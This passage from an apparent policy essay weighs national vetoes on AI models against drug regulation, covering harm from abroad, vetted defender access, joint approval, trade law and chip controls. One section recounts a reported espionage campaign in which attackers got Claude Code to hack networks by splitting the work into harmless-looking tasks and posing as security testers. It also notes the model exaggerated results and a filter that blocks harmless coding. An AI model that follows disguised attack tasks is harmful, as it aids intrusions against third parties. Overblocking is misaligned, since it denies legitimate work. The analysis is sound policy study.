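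AISI describes the four-month lag as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. A complete national refusal would waste much of that window, because the country's own hospitals, banks and software companies could not use the model to prepare. They would do better if the regulator gave them access first, as the US government did when it restored Mythos 5 to operators of critical infrastructure before anyone else.

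## Harm from models used outside the country

A country can protect its patients from a toxic drug by keeping it out of pharmacies, but an AI model can harm people who have never used it. If a country bans a model, someone abroad could still use it to break into the computers of a hospital in that country and force the hospital to cancel operations.

### Where the harm comes from

Take all the harm that a country's people can expect from a released model, and divide it into three shares that add up to 1:

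- a, from lawful use at home, which would end if the country refused the model
- b, from leaked use at home, by people who would get around the refusal (earlier, b stood for a share of profit)
- c, from use abroad

A host country's veto removes at most a unless the developer withdraws or changes the model everywhere. It removes less than a if lawful users switch to an equivalent model.

The numbers below are illustrative.

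| Product | a | b | c | Who suffers the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic drug | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | The person who takes it |
| Companion chatbot | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | The user |
| Model useful for cyberattacks | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | Anyone who depends on a connected computer |
| Model that helps to make a pathogen | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 | Anyone who can catch the disease |

Refusing the drug prevents up to 95 percent of the harm, compared with at most 10 percent for the cyberattack model. If attacks made with that model would cost the country €1 billion a year, it would still lose at least €900 million after the refusal. Ending all leaked use as well would save it only another €50 million.

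The share from abroad is large for cyberattacks because most potential attackers live in other countries. If attackers were spread evenly among the world's internet users and ignored borders when choosing victims, a country with 1 percent of those users would receive 99 percent of its attacks from abroad. Real attackers are not spread evenly, but criminals have a good reason to choose foreign victims, because the victims' police cannot easily arrest them. The lawful share is above zero because some people at home would try an attack only if the tool were easy to get.

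A companion chatbot is much more like a drug. If it encourages a lonely teenager to stop eating, the harm falls on the teenager and the family, and what the same chatbot tells somebody in Brazil doesn't affect them. Leakage is likely to be higher than for a drug because a VPN is cheap and the user needs no doctor. Some teenagers would also move to another chatbot, so a veto would probably prevent less than the full 90 percent.

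Sexual images made from a real person's photograph are harder to tie to one country. The woman in the picture may never have used Grok, and somebody in another country can make the image. But people who do this to a private individual often know her, and many of them live nearby, so Indonesia's block may have protected ordinary Indonesians fairly well. A famous actress has potential abusers all over the world, so she would benefit more from the restrictions X applied to all its users.

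Help with making a pathogen belongs at the other end of the scale. Someone planning mass murder is unlikely to give up because a website is blocked, so b is larger than a. The disease would also cross borders regardless of whom its maker meant to kill. A small neutral country might have few enemies who would try to hack it, but an epidemic that started on another continent could still reach it.

Carpenter and Ezell call this kind of danger "highly diffusive and contagious risk". Software without AI can spread in a similar way. In 2017 Russian military hackers released the malicious program NotPetya through Ukrainian accounting software, and it disabled computers at the Danish shipping company Maersk, which put its losses at up to $300 million. A Danish ban on the hackers' tools would not have helped Maersk.

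Medicines can also cause harm outside the country where they are used. When doctors in one country overuse an antibiotic, resistant bacteria can spread to countries that prescribe it carefully. For most drugs, though, c is close to zero, and regulators can check this because an injured patient's medical record usually lists what the patient took. Carpenter and Ezell mention a medical subfield that studies heart damage from cancer treatments. After a cyberattack, however, investigators may never learn which model the attacker used, or in which country.

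### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using its model Claude to break into computer networks. It named the group GTG-1002 and described it as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

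The attackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude carry out long programming tasks. After a human chose a target, Claude mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The attackers split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences.

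Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one sequence it worked for one to four hours, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. People also decided when to use stolen passwords and which data to take.

Anthropic did not say where the operators were. It did not offer Claude in China, so anyone using it from there had already evaded the company's restrictions. If one of the targets was a bank in France, a French ban on Claude would have protected it only if the operators were in France and could not evade the ban. Anthropic ended this use by closing the group's accounts as it identified them, over about ten days. A provider can close the accounts of users in any country, which the bank's regulator cannot do.

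Outside experts doubted parts of the account. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published none of the usual technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses or file samples, that other companies could use to check the claims and search their own networks. Dan Tentler, who runs the security firm Phobos Group, questioned why a model would cooperate so reliably with attackers when other users often run into refusals and errors. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that such claims were meant to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

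Anthropic's own report supports some of this scepticism. The group relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source hacking tools, and Claude's output often exaggerated its results. The output included passwords that did not work and public information presented as a discovery, so the attackers had to check it.

These doubts affect the estimate of total harm more than the share that came from abroad. Even if Claude did half of the work instead of 80 to 90 percent, people outside the reach of a French veto would still have attacked the French bank. But if the group would have broken into the same networks without Claude, the model added little harm, and even withdrawing it worldwide would have prevented little. Anthropic's evidence does not settle whether the group would have succeeded without Claude. The same question applies to the recent attack on South Korean banks, in which the intruder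 reportedly used a DeepSeek model.

### What defenders lose

A veto can also increase the harm from foreign attackers, because they keep the model while the country's own defenders lose it.

Let x be the proportion by which the remaining harm grows because defenders at home have lost the model. The veto reduces total harm only if

a > x(b + c)

For the model useful for cyberattacks, a is 0.10 and b + c is 0.90, so the veto increases the total harm once x exceeds about 11 percent. If x were 15 percent, the remaining harm would grow from 90 percent of the original total to 103.5 percent, and the country would have been safer without its veto. For the toxic drug, the remaining harm would have to become twenty times as large before the refusal increased the total harm.

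Nobody has measured x, but the results of Project Glasswing suggest that it could be substantial. Under this programme, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to look for flaws in their own software. By June they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, which would give defenders limited time to prepare. Anthropic sells these models, so it has an interest in describing them as essential.

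A country that refused the model would still get some of the benefit. If Microsoft uses Mythos in the United States to find a flaw in Windows, Danish computers get the update too. Denmark would lose help with software that nobody else uses, such as a bank's own payment system, and with mistakes in how a hospital has set up its network. Danish companies that sell software abroad would also be less able to protect their foreign customers. The loss therefore depends on how much of a country's important software is made and maintained at home.

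### When Europe got access to Mythos

European governments spent much of 2026 trying to get Mythos, which they had not vetoed. Their efforts give some idea of how much harm officials thought its absence could cause.

Britain had access to Mythos Preview before the EU did, as its AI Security Institute tested the model before release. In mid-April, an Anthropic executive said British banks would have the model within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). But at the start of June, Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, a Romanian report drawing on the Financial Times, still described the British government as the only known holder outside the United States. The banks may have waited longer than planned, or received access without an announcement.

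In late May, after European Commission officials travelled to San Francisco, Anthropic offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would be the first EU agency to have it. But the two sides had not agreed on terms, including, according to Mediafax, how much access Anthropic might get to European systems while ENISA used the model.

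On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Each organisation first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic did not name the countries, but Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a list that an unnamed source gave the Financial Times, which includes France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium and Sweden.

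Anthropic launched Mythos 5 a week later for vetted partners only, but it soon went offline under the US export order. When the order ended, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said the company was still working with the US government to restore foreign partners' access to Mythos 5. The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Neither ENISA nor Britain's AI Security Institute got the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

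| Date in 2026 | What was available in the EU |
|---|---|
| April and May | Mythos Preview to no EU agency |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview offered to more vetted organisations, reportedly including some in seven EU countries |
| 9 June | Fable 5 to the public, Mythos 5 to vetted partners only |
| 12 June | Neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 to the public again, with foreign partners' access to Mythos 5 unresolved |
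| 10 September | Mythos 5 confirmed at ENISA, without Mythos 5.1 |

The export order did not name Mythos Preview, so European organisations that already had it could presumably keep using it. The date the first of them received Mythos Preview is not public, nor is the date they got Mythos 5.

ENISA got access to Anthropic's Mythos about five months after the first preview and more than three months after the offer. OpenAI had already given the agency GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). European officials wanted to study the most dangerous models. The Commission's recall warning in September showed that they also wanted to be able to remove them. A complete refusal would have made the models harder to study.

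The long wait shows that the EU valued access, but it doesn't show how much damage the delay did. ENISA tests models and advises governments, but it does not run Europe's hospitals or power stations. No public evidence links the delay to an attack that earlier access would have prevented.

### Can access be limited to vetted defenders?

A regulator could keep a model from the public but let approved organisations use it for defence. The FDA did something similar when it eventually approved thalidomide in 1998 for a complication of leprosy. It required doctors, pharmacies and patients to register and take precautions against exposure during pregnancy.

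If vetted access reduced x from 15 percent to 5 percent in the earlier example, the remaining harm would grow from 90 to only 94.5 percent of the original total. The veto would then reduce total harm by 5.5 percent instead of increasing it by 3.5 percent. Vetted access could therefore make a refusal reduce harm when it would otherwise increase it, though most of the harm would remain.

A host country cannot arrange this alone, because the developer has to agree to serve the approved organisations and the developer's home government has to allow it. The EU had to negotiate for months over access to Mythos for a single agency. A country that had just banned the developer's main product could hardly expect faster treatment, and the few customers remaining there would be worth little to the developer.

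Vetting also becomes harder as the list grows. Anthropic had about 200 partners in June, and thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. If each approved organisation had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of letting an attacker use its account, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be 18 percent with 200 organisations, and the expected number of breaches would be 200 a year with 200,000. The provider could close those accounts when it noticed the misuse, but Anthropic took ten days to map GTG-1002's operation after detecting it. That group also pretended to be security professionals, so the provider would have to verify its customers' identities rather than rely on what they tell the model.

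A short list protects large companies and the software they maintain for others, but leaves out many smaller defenders, such as a town's water company or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program. These defenders could use a public model with safeguards, though it may refuse some legitimate work. For example, Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 blocks the technique behind the June order in over 99 percent of cases but also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often.

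Older models can find some of the same flaws as Mythos. Anthropic says GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could also find those in the disputed Fable 5 demonstration. If that is right, defenders without Mythos lose less than one might expect from the length of the waiting list, at least for simple flaws.

Many organisations would also struggle to act on what a better model found. In an ENISA survey, 45 percent of companies that manage IT services for others took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, and 43 percent had carried out no cybersecurity assessment in a full year, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026). A hospital that depends on one of the slower companies gains little when a flaw is found earlier, and may be worse off once attackers can study the published fix. Its government could pay for faster patching without a foreign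 developer's consent, and this would protect the hospital against attackers at home and abroad, whichever model they used.

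## Joint approval and control of chips and cloud computing

A country could try to extend its veto in two ways. It could persuade other countries to refuse the same models. The developer would then have more revenue at stake, and fewer people abroad could use a refused model to attack the country, which would support the first and third premises of the drug analogy. The country could also withhold something developers need, such as advanced chips, if it controls the supply. This mainly supports the fourth premise, that no equivalent product arrives by another route, because a rival short of computing power will struggle to train one.

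### How drug regulators share work

In 1990, regulators and drug-industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). It writes technical guidelines on topics such as running clinical trials, and has agreed on a common format for drug applications, so a company can send largely the same file to several regulators. A guideline has no force in a country until that country's regulator adopts it.

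Some regulators also rely on each other's reviews. Since January 2024, companies have been able to use an approval from the FDA or another trusted regulator to apply in Britain, where the drug agency aims to decide the simplest cases within 60 days. Under Project Orbis, which the FDA started in 2019 for cancer drugs, regulators review an application at the same time and discuss it together. That September, the United States, Australia and Canada approved the same pair of drugs for endometrial cancer on the same day.

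Regulators still make their own decisions, and they sometimes disagree about the same evidence. In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Six months later the European Medicines Agency's expert committee recommended refusing it.

The EU is the main exception. For many new medicines, a company submits one application and the European Commission decides once for all member states. This is a true shared veto, but the member states also share a court and a body of law.

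Small countries could gain a lot from common tests for AI without sharing a veto. Suppose twenty countries are each worth $12 million a year to a developer, and each wants tests that cost $50 million. None of them can get the tests alone. If they demanded twenty different sets, the developer would have to spend $1 billion to serve markets worth $240 million. If they all required the same tests and accepted the same results, it would pay $50 million once, plus perhaps $1 million per country for paperwork, and still earn $170 million.

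Denmark could then refuse a model that the other nineteen countries had approved. But shared tests do little about harm from abroad unless the countries also refuse models jointly.

Governments have begun the technical part of this work. Carpenter and Ezell note that after Britain set up its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), the United States, Japan and Canada set up similar bodies. Several of these institutes have since run joint testing exercises, but the institutes cannot block a model's release.

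### Why European drug rules became stricter

Countries that don't act together might weaken their rules to attract developers, but Europe's drug rules moved towards the stricter American ones. According to Carpenter and Ezell, European regulators used to accept cheaper experiments that measured fewer benefits and risks, let companies summarise their data instead of reporting it in full, and set a lower standard for approval than American regulators did.

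One likely reason Europe could tighten its rules is that drug companies could not escape them by moving. A company that wants to sell a drug in France needs approval there no matter where it makes the drug, whereas a manufacturer can avoid a pollution rule by moving its factory abroad and still sell its goods in the country it left. A drug company that has already run large trials for the FDA can also give European regulators the full results at little extra cost.

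The same could happen with AI if one large market required rigorous tests, since other countries could then ask for the results with little extra effort. Currently, neither the EU nor the United States requires approval before a developer releases a frontier model. Drug companies also had decades to adjust, whereas a developer may replace a frontier model within a year.

Carpenter and Ezell also see a disadvantage in too much uniformity. When countries try different rules, they can learn which ones work, and regulators still have much to learn about testing AI. A common minimum standard would leave countries some room to experiment.

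### Certifying countries

Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues proposed a stronger form of cooperation in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). It would work roughly as follows:

1. Countries agree on minimum standards for civilian AI.
2. An international body checks whether each country has adopted the standards and enforces them. It certifies countries, and leaves each one to regulate its own developers.
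3. Members ban imports of AI products from uncertified countries, including goods whose supply chains use AI.
4. Members refuse to export specialised inputs, such as AI chips, to those countries.

Trager and colleagues suggest that certification could depend on the last two steps, so a member that kept trading with outsiders would lose its certificate.

Aviation safety already works somewhat like this. In May 2021, the US aviation regulator decided that its Mexican counterpart no longer met international standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until September 2023, even though the decision was not a judgment of any particular airline's safety.

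*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) points to similar monitoring of countries by the International Maritime Organization and by the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. It also discusses inspecting large data centres, a more intrusive option partly modelled on international nuclear inspections.

Import bans would be hard to apply to goods because customs officers can't see whether, for example, a toy company used an uncertified model to design a doll. The scheme also leaves out military AI, which might make it easier for governments to accept, but they could still build dangerous models for their armed forces.

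### If one large producer stays out

Suppose a large country's AI companies earn 20 a year in the member countries, and meeting the standards would cost them 15, including sales lost to delay. If members can cut off 80 percent of those earnings, staying out costs the companies 16, so they would want their government to join. If members can cut off only half, staying out costs them 10, so they would prefer that it stay out. But if members also withheld chips that would have earned the companies another 30, staying out would cost them 40. The chip export ban could therefore matter more than the import ban.

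However, if the country's government regards leadership in AI as a national goal, it may stay out even when joining would be more profitable for its companies.

A holdout would also weaken the protection that members get. In the earlier example of a model useful for cyberattacks, one country's refusal removed at most 10 percent of the harm, because 85 percent came from use abroad. Suppose members account for 60 percent of that foreign use, and their refusals stop two-thirds of it. Together, the refusals would remove 44 percent of the harm (0.10 + 0.85 × 0.6 × 2/3). But if three-quarters of the blocked attackers switched to a similar model from the holdout, the reduction would shrink to 11 percent.

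The result also depends on which country stays out. If China stayed out, members could stop their businesses from using Chinese models, but individuals could still download the weights. If the United States did, members would have to give up many of the best models, including those their own defenders want. Members also could not withhold Nvidia's chips from American developers, although the Netherlands and Japan could withhold some of the machines needed to make such chips.

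### A trade dispute over online gambling

A country that refuses foreign models may also break trade law. The closest precedent is a dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO) over gambling websites. In 2003 Antigua and Barbuda, a small Caribbean country, complained that American laws kept its companies from taking online bets from Americans.

Under the WTO's agreement on services, each country lists the services it will open to foreign suppliers. The United States had listed "other recreational services", and in 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body decided that these included gambling. It treated the American ban on remote betting as a quota of zero, which broke the commitment. The agreement also lets countries restrict trade when necessary to protect public morals, and the Appellate Body accepted that the ban could qualify. But the American defence failed because another US law appeared to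 let American companies take remote bets on horse races, so the United States had not shown that it treated foreign companies equally.

An AI regulator should therefore apply the same tests to domestic and foreign models. It could then defend a refusal as necessary to protect public order or health. It might not even need a defence, because it is unclear which existing commitments cover a chatbot on a foreign server.

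Trager and colleagues' scheme would be harder to defend, because its members would refuse even safe models from uncertified countries. WTO rules generally forbid a WTO member to favor one member's suppliers over another's. Governments could argue that they can't verify a model's safety without reliable oversight in its home country, or they could invoke the national security exception.

Even a country that wins such a case may gain little. The United States did not open its market to Antigua's gambling companies. Antigua asked to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, but in 2007 arbitrators allowed it $21 million a year, which it could collect by suspending American intellectual property rights. The Appellate Body has also had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses can appeal and leave the case unresolved. Trade law is therefore a reason to design a veto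 carefully, but it probably would not stop a large country determined to use one.

### Reaching developers through their chips

A developer with no revenue in the United States may still depend on American technology. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use to train frontier models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. US export law covers many chips made abroad with American technology or software, so the US government can require a licence even for a shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia.

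In the earlier calculation, a developer complied if the cost of compliance, K, was less than bV + P, the sales it would lose to a block plus the expected penalty. Control of chips adds another term, I, the profit it would lose without them:

K < bV + P + I

Even a developer with no American customers or assets should comply if losing its chips would cost it 20 a year and compliance costs 4.

Cloud computing gives a government more control than chip sales do. A seller cannot take back a chip once it is in a customer's building, but a cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes. The company first has to know who the customer is, though, and a developer can hide behind a subsidiary or a reseller.

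### American controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The restriction also applies to foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore also needs a licence.

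In January 2026 the Commerce Department began deciding case by case whether to license some chips for China, which it had normally refused to do, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Covington's *US Commerce Department revises license review policy for exports* (2026) explains that the change covered Nvidia's H200 and that exporters first had to have the chips tested in an American laboratory. By late November, though, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

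Chinese companies could still rent chips that they weren't allowed to buy. The rule on remote access that the department issued on 16 November tries to close this gap. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or other embargoed countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced ones. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

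The department framed the rule around chip sales, probably because its authority over remote use is doubtful. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence or may lose access to future chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report on their use. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the department thinks these five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips being diverted.

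By a rough calculation, 750 H100s would need a little over seven months to perform the 5.8 × 10^24 calculations that Epoch AI estimates went into Kimi K2.5. This assumes that each chip can perform about 10^15 calculations a second and that training uses 40 percent of that. Reaching 10^25 calculations, the point at which the EU presumes a systemic risk, would take more than a year. A Chinese developer could still train a strong model on rented chips below the limit, but it would fall behind companies that can finish in weeks.

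Congress may go further. In early December its leaders agreed to attach three bills on chips to the annual defence bill, although none had yet become law. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes all three. The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track where their advanced chips are. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to the export rules. The Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, which shows how much the United States depends on companies such as the Dutch firm ASML. A fourth bill, outside this package, would give the Commerce Department clear authority over remote access.

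### Smuggling, rented chips and Chinese progress

The best-known suspected case of smuggling involves Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that rents computing power to Chinese companies. It reportedly made deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion, and some of the chips may have gone to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The Justice Department has since taken over a criminal investigation. No court has yet found that Megaspeed broke the law.

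Renting is easier to measure than smuggling. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that chips rented abroad could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. If China's total doubles every year, losing a quarter of it would set the country back about five months.

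Singh also reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. DePue made the claim in a social media post, and it needs confirmation. If he is right, the companies' progress shows that enforcement has been weak, not that they can do without American chips.

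By May 2026, more than three years after the controls began, the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the frontier. Nobody knows how close Chinese developers would be without the controls, so this small gap doesn't show that the controls failed.

In a simple model, leaks greatly shorten the delay caused by cutting off a developer's chips. Suppose the developer normally quadruples its computing power each year and, through better methods, triples what it gets from each chip, for a twelvefold gain. If its supply of new computing power stopped completely, better methods alone would take about two years and three months to produce the same gain. If smuggling and rented chips still let it double its computing power every year, it would need less than 17 months.

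A long cutoff also gives China more reason to build its own chips, which would eventually remove the leverage. In response to the November rule, China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and threatened unspecified measures, according to VOA.

Controlling chips cannot stop people from using models that developers have already published. A server with eight data-centre chips can run a compressed copy of Kimi K2.5, and data centres are allowed to rent more than 90 times that many H100s to Chinese companies without a licence. The controls could seriously limit the service of a company with ten million simultaneous users, which would need 800,000 chips if each server handled 100 conversations at once. But an attacker who needs only one conversation would need at most eight chips, and could rent them from a provider that has no reason to be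 suspicious.

The controls also differ from a release veto in purpose, since licensing officers consider who will use the chips and where, not whether the resulting model is safe. The United States could add a safety condition, for example by licensing chips only for data centres whose customers submit their largest models for testing before release. Foreign developers might then have to satisfy American regulators even if they had no American customers. But they would have good reason to suspect Washington was using safety to hold back competitors, because American officials openly say the controls protect the country's lead.

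### What governments have agreed

In September 2026, President Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on AI and set up a channel to warn each other about serious incidents, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun. The two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency.

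Exchanging test methods could be a first step towards common standards like those the ICH writes for drugs, but it would give neither government any say over the other's models. The incident channel resembles the systems through which drug regulators learn about side effects after a medicine is on sale. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share with each other.

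Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). A shared veto would be such a rule, so the United States is unlikely to accept one under Trump. China might also object to foreign officials judging its models, despite Xi's call for coordination.

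The other agreement that autumn involved companies instead of countries. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and other news reports, the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor's warning might persuade a company to delay a model, but the company would still decide. No foreign government or Chinese developer signed the accord.
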